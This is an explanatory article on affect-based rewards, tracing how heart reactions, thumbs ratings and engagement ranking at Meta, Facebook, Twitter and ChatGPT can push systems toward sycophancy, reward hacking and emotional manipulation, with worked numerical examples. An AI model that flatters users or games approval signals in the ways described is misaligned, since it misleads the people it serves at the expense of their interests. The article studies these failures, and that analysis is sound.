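# Affect-based rewards for AI systems and the risk of optimising emotional engagement

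## What an affect-based reward is and how it shapes a system

An affect-based reward is a numerical score given to an AI system for how well it did, computed from evidence of how its users feel. The evidence can be a thumbs-up, the wording of the next message, a tone of voice, a smile, a heartbeat, or the fact that the person kept talking. Affect is psychologists' word for a feeling state, which they often describe on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. Contentment and elation, for example, are both pleasant but differ in arousal. *Emotion in reinforcement learning agents and robots* surveys a separate literature on emotions modelled inside the machine.

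Suppose a company lets users tap a heart under any of its chatbot's replies. Each week it collects the replies that drew hearts, adjusts the chatbot to write more like them, and releases the new version to the same users. Whatever draws hearts becomes more common, even if nobody at the company knows what that is. Companies run similar loops on real products at various speeds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight successive models that Meta used for its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between August 2024 and April 2025. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the coding-tool company Cursor has used users' reactions to produce a new model as often as every five hours.

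### Reward signals, reward models and RLHF

An affect-based reward is a reward signal, a number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model writes several replies to a prompt, the reward signals rate each one, and an update makes the higher-rated replies more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. Training usually uses several signals, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

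People cannot rate every reply that training produces, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict how people would rate it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid annotators typically see two replies and pick the better one. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and developers tune it until the scores match the picks according to the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

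The reward model predicts an even chance that an annotator will prefer either of two responses with equal scores, and about an 88% chance that they will prefer a response that leads by 2. Developers then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. An affect-based reward replaces or supplements the annotator's judgement with the user's emotional reaction.

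### Feeling, expression, endorsement and welfare

Suppose a user describes a quarrel with her sister, and the chatbot replies that the sister is entirely in the wrong. The user may tap the heart button because she feels relieved, or out of politeness while feeling very little. A month later, after thinking it over, she may wish the chatbot had asked what her sister said. Her tap doesn't measure how her life goes, such as whether she and her sister are still speaking a year later.

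A sensor or a form captures only what the user expresses, and people may express themselves differently when they think it counts. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 museum visitors train a program to play a Mario game by pressing keys for good and bad moves. They told some visitors that their facial expressions would also train the program, though only the keypresses were used. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, which let a classifier predict their keypresses from their faces more accurately. This isn't evidence that the expressions had become a better record of what the visitors felt.

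### The feedback loop

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran the whole feedback loop on Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. Users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About one message in a thousand gets one. The first weakness is that users often send a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the heart may be weak evidence about the reply it is attached to.

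The way data is recorded also affects what a system learns. The dataset marks a reply with a heart as 1 and every other reply as 0, so a user's silence counts against a reply even if the user was happy with it. Missing examples cause problems too. Cursor's engineers at first discarded examples in which their model issued an invalid command. Training then favoured invalid commands on tasks the model was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty.

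Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million examples to estimate the chance that a reply will receive a heart. Such a model learns whatever tends to accompany hearts. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The model sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals of unsafe requests, because few people respond to a refusal with a heart.

Then the team trained three versions of the assistant, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. The weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 version drew 9.7% more Love reactions than the 0 version, and the 0.3 version drew 28% more, an increase from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and the gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.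 The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% in the 0 version to 2.0% in the 0.1 version and 2.8% in the 0.3 version. The 0.3 version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had typed gibberish.

That version also lost 16% on the helpfulness score, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of a 28% gain "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The evidence for the 9.7% result is weaker than for the 28%. The significance test treats every prompt as independent, though one user may send many, and even on that assumption the p-value is 0.034.

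A feedback loop forms when the changed system interacts with the same users, and by then the reward model may be out of date. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on data up to September 2024. It agreed with annotators on 72.5% of static comparisons from that month but only 57.2% of those from the next month, where guessing would give 50%. Users may change as well. A person who has had weeks of effusive replies may come to expect them, and her later heart reactions then train the system towards a preference that it created. Formal work on incentives to influence users starts from this change in users.

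### The kinds of signal

Explicit feedback is given deliberately by a user, such as a rating. Implicit feedback is inferred by a developer from the user's behaviour or bodily signals. It takes considerable interpretation, as methods for scoring text show. *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025) scores the emotion in a simulated user's next turn as +1, 0 or −1. *WildReward* (2026) grades real follow-up messages on a finer scale, where "Okay, next question" is neutral and only clear positive emotion counts as positive. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) adds a separate reward for laughter.

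A system can be rewarded for continued use without reading the user's emotions. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a chatbot's reply engaging if the user sent another message after it. The replies came from chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters on the app Chai.

| Signal | What it records | Given on purpose? | Where developers use it |
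|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Thumbs, hearts or stars on a reply | Yes | Products, including ChatGPT, Meta AI and Chai |
| Text sentiment | Emotional wording of the user's next message | Usually not | Mostly research as a reward; products also track it in tests |
| Voice | Pitch, pace, loudness, laughter | Usually not | Laboratories and some products, such as Hume AI's voice assistants |
| Face | Expressions on camera | Usually not | Laboratories and field trials, such as a tutoring robot in preschools |
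| Physiology | Heart rate, sweating, brain activity | No | Mostly laboratories |
| Continued use | Further messages, session length, return visits | No | Products, including Chai and Meta's AI characters |

Two chatbots trained on "what users like" could learn opposite habits if they use different signals to measure it. A goodbye that ends the chat would probably count as a success when the signal is Meta's hearts, but it counts as a failure under Chai's labels.

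### Why designers want these signals

One reason to use implicit signals is that they cost less to collect than explicit ratings. Irvine and colleagues point out that standard RLHF needs contractors to rank tens of thousands of replies for each system, whereas their own dataset of 50 million partial conversations came from ordinary use of the app. Implicit signals also keep arriving after people tire of giving explicit feedback. Li and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which trainers gave plenty of feedback early on and very little later.

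A better argument than cost is that users' reactions come from the people the system is supposed to serve. Annotators follow guidelines that a company wrote, and Han and colleagues argue that their judgements may not match what everyday users care about. Rewards based on a user's reactions could in principle fit the system to that user, though the survey *Artificial Emotion* (2025) warns that training on average preferences leads to one uniform "helpful assistant" manner. Feelings also carry information, and a tutor or a crisis line that ignored distress would be a bad one. Parr (2026), in *Affect, Learning, and Choice*, describes valence as a mental representation of value that guides behaviour alongside external rewards.

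Jackson and colleagues add that real users are hard to fool, so each trick the model learns in effect becomes a bug report. This argument is persuasive for code, because users can see whether it runs, but much weaker for flattery, because users are pleased by it and don't report it.

### Four uses of affect data

Developers put the same data to four uses, which differ in how strongly they affect the system's behaviour. The mildest is adapting a single reply. A voice assistant that detects frustration can answer more briefly and then discard the signal, so a misreading makes only one exchange awkward. Chai's method has a stronger effect. Its chatbot drafts several replies, and the user sees only the one the reward model scores highest. The chatbot itself never changes, but any error in the reward model now affects every message.

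Monitoring means tracking a figure, such as the share of replies with hearts, and having staff investigate when it falls. The figure affects the product only if people decide to make a change.

The third use is choosing between versions. In week-long A/B tests, Meta gave randomly chosen users either the new character model or the current one and compared engagement, meaning measured use. Nie and colleagues count its breadth (roughly, how much of the week people used the product at all) and its depth (how much the active users used it). Seven of the eight released models raised both. Choosing once among a few candidates has a small effect, but repeating the choice over many releases steers the product towards whatever raises the metric.

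The signal shapes a system most strongly when it is a training target, because thousands of small updates all move the model towards whatever raises the score. Meta's character team found that users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, so it used predictions of user behaviour only to help pick example replies for training. The main reward came from annotators' rankings of which reply was more engaging. OpenAI did add thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for its ChatGPT update of April 2025, which it began to roll back within days because the model had become sycophantic. Its pre-release A/B tests had looked good, but thumbs were among their measures too, and a test that relies on the same signal as the training will tend to miss the same faults.

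### Proxies and Goodhart's law

A heart is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants. Goodhart's law holds that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy case with three possible replies. Two are common, at 49% each, and have a true acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true acceptability of 0.4. The reward is 60% true acceptability and 40% some spurious feature, say gushing warmth, on which the third reply does best. The rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst reply scores highest. On ordinary traffic this reward still looks sound, because it ranks the two common replies correctly and the bad one rarely appears.

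Now let the system draft several replies and send the one with the highest reward. Carrying the example's numbers through gives these averages:

| Replies drafted | Average reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The reward rises with each row of the table. Quality also rises at first, then falls sharply as the search keeps finding the rare bad reply that scores highly.

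Experiments with language models show a similar curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that true reward first rises with the square root of the optimisation effort and later stalls or declines. Effort here is K, a measure of how far the trained model's replies have moved from the original model's. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the true gain can never exceed

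σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in true quality among replies, M the number of comparisons behind the reward model, and p the share of all replies that suit a given prompt. Because the data enter through a logarithm, supporting twice the effort takes roughly the square of the data. How bad things get past that point depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that if extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme successes, further optimisation goes from useless to harmful.

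The bound assumes that the comparisons, however noisy, reflect true quality, but hearts may not. A company that collects more hearts can predict them better, but this doesn't make them a better measure of the user's interests.

Meta's characters are an example from a deployed product. For the twelfth version, the reward model preferred the new replies to the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed and engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep the preference rate on user conversations below 65%. The A/B test revealed the failure through a drop in engagement, so the same test would pass a model that raised engagement at its users' expense.

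Such a failure can be hard to see from outside. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that large models that over-optimise a proxy come to look good under evaluation without meeting the real objective, and rarely collapse altogether. When the proxy is approval, the likely result is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The reply that blamed the sister is sycophantic if the chatbot gave it because such replies draw hearts. Manipulation means influencing a person by exploiting weaknesses or hiding relevant facts, in ways the person would object to if aware of them. A chatbot that kept the same user talking by telling her that nobody else would listen to her would be manipulating her. Training can produce both behaviours by trial and error, without the system having a plan.

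## How social media ranking came to reward strong emotion

Years before Meta trained an assistant on users' heart reactions, Facebook counted emotional reactions to decide which posts people saw. This episode is unusually well documented because Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a group of news organisations reported on redacted copies in October 2021.

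### How an engagement ranker works

Most people's friends and followed accounts publish more than anyone could read, so a social media company has to put the posts in some order. An engagement ranker does this by predicting use. For each post, it estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, comment on it, share it and so on. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and sorts the posts by their totals:

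score = w_like × P(like) + w_comment × P(comment) + w_share × P(share) + …

Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 30. If a user has a 10% chance of liking a post and a 1% chance of commenting on it, the like adds 0.1 to the post's score and the comment adds 0.3, so the comment counts three times as much even though it is a tenth as likely.

The ranker learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. Twitter's ranker in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweets, replies and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Facebook has said its predictions can draw on more than 10,000 signals. It doesn't publish its weights, as *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*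 (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post article on the leaked documents, notes.

A ranker selects from posts that people have written, much as Chai's reward model selects among a chatbot's drafts. The feedback loop therefore depends partly on authors, who notice which posts spread and write more posts like those.

### Facebook's reaction weights

In late 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than they used to. In *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz describes the company's response, a metric called "meaningful social interactions" that staff built in little more than a month and launched in early 2018. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text earned 5, an RSVP to an event earned 15, and a comment, message or reshare that Facebook deemed "significant" earned 30. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for how close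 the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

The stated aim was to find a better measure than time spent. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said at the launch that Facebook had been slightly overvaluing time and undervaluing meaningful contact with other people. Staff based the weights partly on what users valued, surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. The weights also partly reflected what kept people posting. Staff studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write.

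Merrill and Oremus report that from 2017 each emoji reaction ("love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry") counted as much as five likes. The reasoning was that picking an emoji takes an extra step, so it signals a stronger feeling. In the psychologists' terms, the weight rewarded arousal and ignored valence, since an "angry" reaction counted as much as a "love". A Facebook employee asked whether the weighting would give the feed "a higher ratio of controversial than agreeable content" (quoted in Nieman Lab, 2021).

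The weight given to an angry reaction can change which of two posts ranks higher. In this simplified example, post A has 100 likes, and post B has 30 likes and 20 angry reactions. A real ranker would use predicted probabilities and many other signals. The table applies the successive weights that Merrill and Oremus report.

| Period | Weight of "angry" | Post A | Post B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
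| From 2017 | 5 | 100 | 130 | B |
| From some point in 2018 | 4 | 100 | 110 | B |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 100 | 60 | A |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 100 | 30 | A |

The order of these two posts flips at a weight of 3.5, so the 2018 cut would not have changed it. Even the final weight of zero only stops anger from raising a post's rank and doesn't penalise the post.

Facebook was slow to cut the value of reactions in its ranking. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. That July, staff began circulating a proposal to lower the value of several reactions, but the company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute. One employee later wrote that "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Further research found that users consistently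 disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts. In 2020 Facebook first cut all the reactions to the value of 1.5 likes, then set anger to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to 2 likes.

The angry emoji was also a poor guide to what users wanted. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, once publicly encouraged people to use it to show dislike. Anyone who did so while the emoji carried extra weight would have helped similar posts spread. Other reactions had problems too, and an internal note from 2019 warned that people in Myanmar took a "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

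Critics of the Post's article think it exaggerates the role of anger. The Cato Institute points out that every reaction got the same weight and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises the article for leaving such context until late. Weekly totals in a 2020 document support the critics. There were 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions, so at five points per reaction, anger would supply less than 2% of their combined points.

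However, the ranker compares individual posts, and angry reactions were concentrated on certain kinds. A signal that is tiny across the whole network can still determine which of two political posts ranks higher. Facebook's data scientists found that after the company cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence", while their activity on the site didn't change. This is better evidence than the 2019 correlation because it follows a change to the ranking. But Merrill and Oremus don't say how large these reductions were, and Facebook changed other weights at the same time, so the change to the anger weight may not account for all of them.

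Facebook also tried to correct the feed by halving the scores of posts that its systems flagged as bad. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed.

### How authors responded

The metric worked at first. Metz cites an internal note which found that daily users, revenue, time in the feed, and likes and comments between users all rose during 2018. But a memo from that November, titled "Does Facebook reward outrage?", found that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments. The memo predicted that some publishers would profit from this "at the expense of their audience's wellbeing".

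In an internal note of April 2019, Facebook staff recorded complaints from several European political parties that the 2018 change had pushed them towards negative campaigning. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from half to 80%. Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and nobody seems to have checked the estimate. But their complaint is more believable because they said the negative strategy was working.

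If the parties are right, the ranker changed what people posted as well as the order in which posts appeared. Even someone who turned off the ranking would then see angrier posts, because people would still be writing for everyone who had left it on. An experiment that changes a few thousand people's feeds can't detect this.

### Evidence that ranking selects emotional posts

Strong emotion can also spread without a ranker, because people choose to follow angry accounts. Milli and colleagues audited Twitter to separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's ranker would have shown them, and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

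The table gives the difference between the ranked and the chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets typically vary. By a common convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Participants' ratings | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

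The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the other political side (+0.24) and left readers feeling worse about that side (−0.17). They made readers slightly happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. The researchers had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, on the theory that people return to a site that makes them feel good.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to using engagement as a proxy. Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that the ranker makes people spend more time on the site. But overall, users were barely more likely to want its choices than those of a simple chronological list, and they wanted its political choices less.

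Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten or so tweets that each user had said they most wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. So asking people what they want, one of several alternatives to engagement ranking, can introduce its own bias. The test was narrow, though, with only about twenty tweets per user to choose from.

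The audit has other limits. The participants were crowd workers, younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. They rated twenty tweets one by one, which isn't like scrolling through a feed. Earlier ranking also partly shaped which accounts people follow, which would make the chronological feed an imperfect baseline and might hide some of the ranker's effect. Labels from GPT-4, a language model, gave broadly the same results as the participants' ratings, so the findings don't depend only on how angry readers thought the tweeters were.

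### Weaker evidence that it changes people

Ranking could sort posts by emotion without changing how users feel for long. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014), the best-known test of whether feeds affect feelings, found small effects. For a week in January 2012, the researchers hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 Facebook users. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. In one group, each positive post had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being hidden each time the user viewed the feed. In another group, the same applied to negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

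People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote. The effect size was 0.02, a tenth of the conventional threshold for a small effect. They also used about four more negative words per ten thousand, an effect size of 0.001. Hiding negative posts had similarly tiny effects in the opposite direction. The experiment could detect such small differences only because its sample was so large.

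The study by Kramer and colleagues also measured words, and people may match the tone of their feed without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that imitation alone can't explain why people wrote more positive words when negative posts were hidden. But the effect size was only 0.008, which is weak evidence that moods changed.

The effect on how much people wrote may matter more to a company that wants activity. People wrote 3.3% fewer words when positive posts were removed from their feeds and 0.3% fewer when negative posts were. Because people wrote less when their feeds were less emotional, a ranker trained to increase activity might learn to favour emotional posts, even if no engineer had thought about emotion.

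No one had asked the users for specific consent. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

A more recent experiment found larger effects by targeting hostile political posts rather than emotional words. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked posts for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to compromise. Posts with at least four features counted as polarising. Participants first used X normally for three days.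 For the next week, the extension moved polarising posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-degree scale than their control group did, and people who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the trend in American polarisation, though the plausible range for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.1 degrees. In surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among people who saw fewer of the posts and rose by about the same amount among those who saw more. When participants looked back on the week in a final survey, the effects on emotion were no longer significant. That survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it doesn't show whether the change in warmth lasted.

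The experiment also complicates the idea that hostility keeps people engaged. Moving the hostile posts down had no significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes, which fits Facebook's experience when it stopped counting anger. Hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate political ones. But political posts got more engagement than other posts, and about a third of them were hostile. A ranker could therefore show people many hostile posts just by favouring politics.

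The largest tests of Facebook's and Instagram's actual ranking algorithms found little change in attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved a sample of consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on hostility between parties, measured between two weeks and three months after the start. Another study in the same project showed people less content from sources that shared their politics, and this did not reduce polarisation either. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concludes that the project shows the limits of changing feeds to reduce political polarisation.

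A chronological feed is an imperfect test of emotional ranking because it changes many things at once. Guess and colleagues found that it reduced uncivil posts on Facebook but increased political and untrustworthy content on both Facebook and Instagram. These changes may have offset one another. The participants had also used ranked feeds before the experiment, and a few months without them may not undo the effects of that earlier use.

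An experiment on X supports this last explanation. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, assigned nearly 5,000 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranking was turned off. If Facebook works the same way, the election studies would have missed the effect, because they only tested turning the ranking off.

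This experiment is the best evidence here of a lasting change, but it found that change in people's political opinions and in whom they follow. It found no effect on which party they identified with, and the mechanism doesn't require any lasting change in how they felt. The evidence that ranking selects emotional posts is much stronger than the evidence that it leaves people angrier months later.

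### Why more use can mean less welfare

A ranker could still make its users worse off without changing them, by keeping them longer than they want to stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares this to a party where a guest eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad.

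In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side, and the reflective side's preferences count as what the user really wants. Each item in the feed gives the reflective side an average value *v*, but takes time that could have brought the user a value *W* elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the reflective side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. But each item also has a probability *p* of triggering the impulsive side, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. They call *p* the content's "moreishness".

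A visit therefore has two parts. The first lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and the user gains *v* − *W* from each. The second lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and the user loses *W* on each, because she would rather be doing something else. Adding them gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The reflective side also opens the app only if the expected net value isn't negative. Suppose *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

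| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Visits double in length while their value falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting that maximises session length leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. If the platform increases moreishness slightly further, the user quits altogether, so engagement would climb steadily and then collapse.

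Suppose the platform improves its content instead, so that *p* stays at 0 and *q* rises to 0.9. The average visit again lasts 10 items, but it is now worth 10 to the user. A company that looks only at session length can't tell the two cases apart, even if it runs a perfect A/B test and sincerely wants to make its users happy. A greedy company would presumably be slower to look for the mistake.

In the model, content that appeals to impulse isn't always harmful. If moreish content is also better content, a moderate amount of it can raise both session length and welfare, and the two diverge only at higher amounts. The model doesn't include emotion, but anger is a plausible source of moreishness. The Twitter audit's findings are roughly consistent with this, since the ranker increased time on the site and chose political tweets that people said they didn't want.

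The model is probably too optimistic in assuming that users correctly estimate how a visit will affect them, and so never visit when it would leave them worse off. With a moreishness of 0.9, a user who didn't foresee the harm would lose 4 on every visit and keep returning. The model also omits how habits can change what a person enjoys, which is central to economists' accounts of addiction. Some people will reject its starting point, because the reflective side isn't always right about what is good for us. For example, a person may feel guilty about an evening of silly videos that did her no harm.

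### The 2026 verdicts on addictive design

Kleinberg and colleagues argue that how much harm features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, do depends on how moreish the content is. Such features were the subject of a 2026 trial in Los Angeles. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as Kaley or KGM, said that she became addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child and that this worsened her depression and other problems. She testified that likes and notifications gave her an emotional "rush".

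Her lawyers challenged two design features, autoplay and infinite scroll, rather than any particular video or message, because Section 230, a 1996 US law, shields internet companies from liability for what other people post. Lawsuits over chatbots make similar claims about design.

In March the jury found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed and operated their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. It also found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. They took nine days to reach the verdict, which was not unanimous. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

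The verdict is weak evidence on the scientific question. The jury had to decide about one plaintiff. The defence disputed that "social media addiction" is a valid scientific idea. It also blamed her difficulties on alleged abuse by her parents, as FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports. A "substantial factor" doesn't have to be the only or main cause. The case also didn't depend on whether the companies' rankers favoured strong emotion.

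A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. CBS News reports that the jury found Meta had violated state child exploitation laws, while the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) emphasises harm to children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that verdict too.

In early June the Los Angeles judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused the companies' requests for a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and AP (2026) reports that YouTube followed less than a week later. As of July neither company had set out its arguments to the appeal court. The outcome could affect many of the thousands of similar lawsuits still pending.

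## User ratings as reward, and how they produce sycophancy

A company that trains a chatbot on users' ratings has to decide how much each rating counts, as Facebook did with its reactions. Bad weights in a news feed promote the wrong posts from among those people have written, but in a chatbot they change the replies themselves, including replies to users who never rate anything.

### From ratings to a reward model

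A user who gives a thumbs-up has usually seen only one reply. If a chatbot calls her business plan brilliant, she has no honest assessment to compare that with, so her rating doesn't show that she prefers flattery to honesty. Annotators in ordinary RLHF compare two replies side by side, and OpenAI also collects some comparisons of this kind from ChatGPT users.

Developers have to choose which kind of rating to use. Han and colleagues compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down on Meta AI by how well each predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week, controlling for how much the person had used the assistant on the first day. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies given a rating was associated with 8% higher odds of staying for hearts, 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The team chose hearts partly for this reason. But the comparison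 only measures how well each rating predicts retention, and users may also return because the assistant flatters them.

Love reactions are so rare that Han and colleagues oversampled them until they made up a tenth of the reward model's training data. The model predicted users' behaviour well. When it scored the replies of ten earlier versions of the assistant to the same 10,000 prompts, the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions during live tests. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to decide which models to release, but only together with other checks, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone. Predicted Love reactions tended to rise with helpfulness but fall with safety.

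### How training shifts the model towards the reward

Developers want replies that score higher, but they also want to keep the knowledge and fluency of the model they started with. They therefore train the chatbot, which engineers call the policy, to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. For any one prompt, the best possible solution is

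p(y) is proportional to p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β).

Here *y* is a possible reply, p₀(y) is its probability under the starting model, p(y) is its probability after training, and r(y) is its reward. The exponential function, exp, grows very fast, so modest differences in reward can become large differences in probability. "Proportional to" means that the results still need dividing by their total so that the probabilities add up to 1.

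At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another no longer improves the training objective, so r(y) − β · log(p(y)/p₀(y)) must be the same for every reply. Solving for p(y) gives the formula. Real training methods only approximate this solution. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the same result to study flattery, but its β multiplies the reward and so is the inverse of the one here.

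Suppose a user describes a weak business plan and asks for an opinion. The starting model gives an honest answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20% of the time. The main reward, which stands for a careful judgement of quality, is 1.0 for the honest answer and 0.4 for the flattering one. Users would give a thumbs-up to the honest answer half the time and to the flattering one 80% of the time. The developer sets β at 0.2 and adds the thumbs-up rate to the main reward with a weight *w*. The odds of flattery are then

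(0.2/0.8) × exp((0.3w − 0.6)/0.2).

| Weight on thumbs-up (w) | Total reward, honest | Total reward, flattering | Share of flattering answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 5% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 53% |
| 4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 83% |

Training without the thumbs signal almost eliminates flattery. With the signal at a weight of 1, training still cuts flattery from 20% to 5%, so a developer comparing the new model with the starting one would see an improvement. At a weight of 2, flattering and non-flattering answers earn equal reward, and the model returns to its original mix. At 3, flattery rises to 53%. Each step multiplies the odds of flattery by about 4.5, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the third adds 33, so a trial at a low weight is a poor guide to the effect of a higher one.

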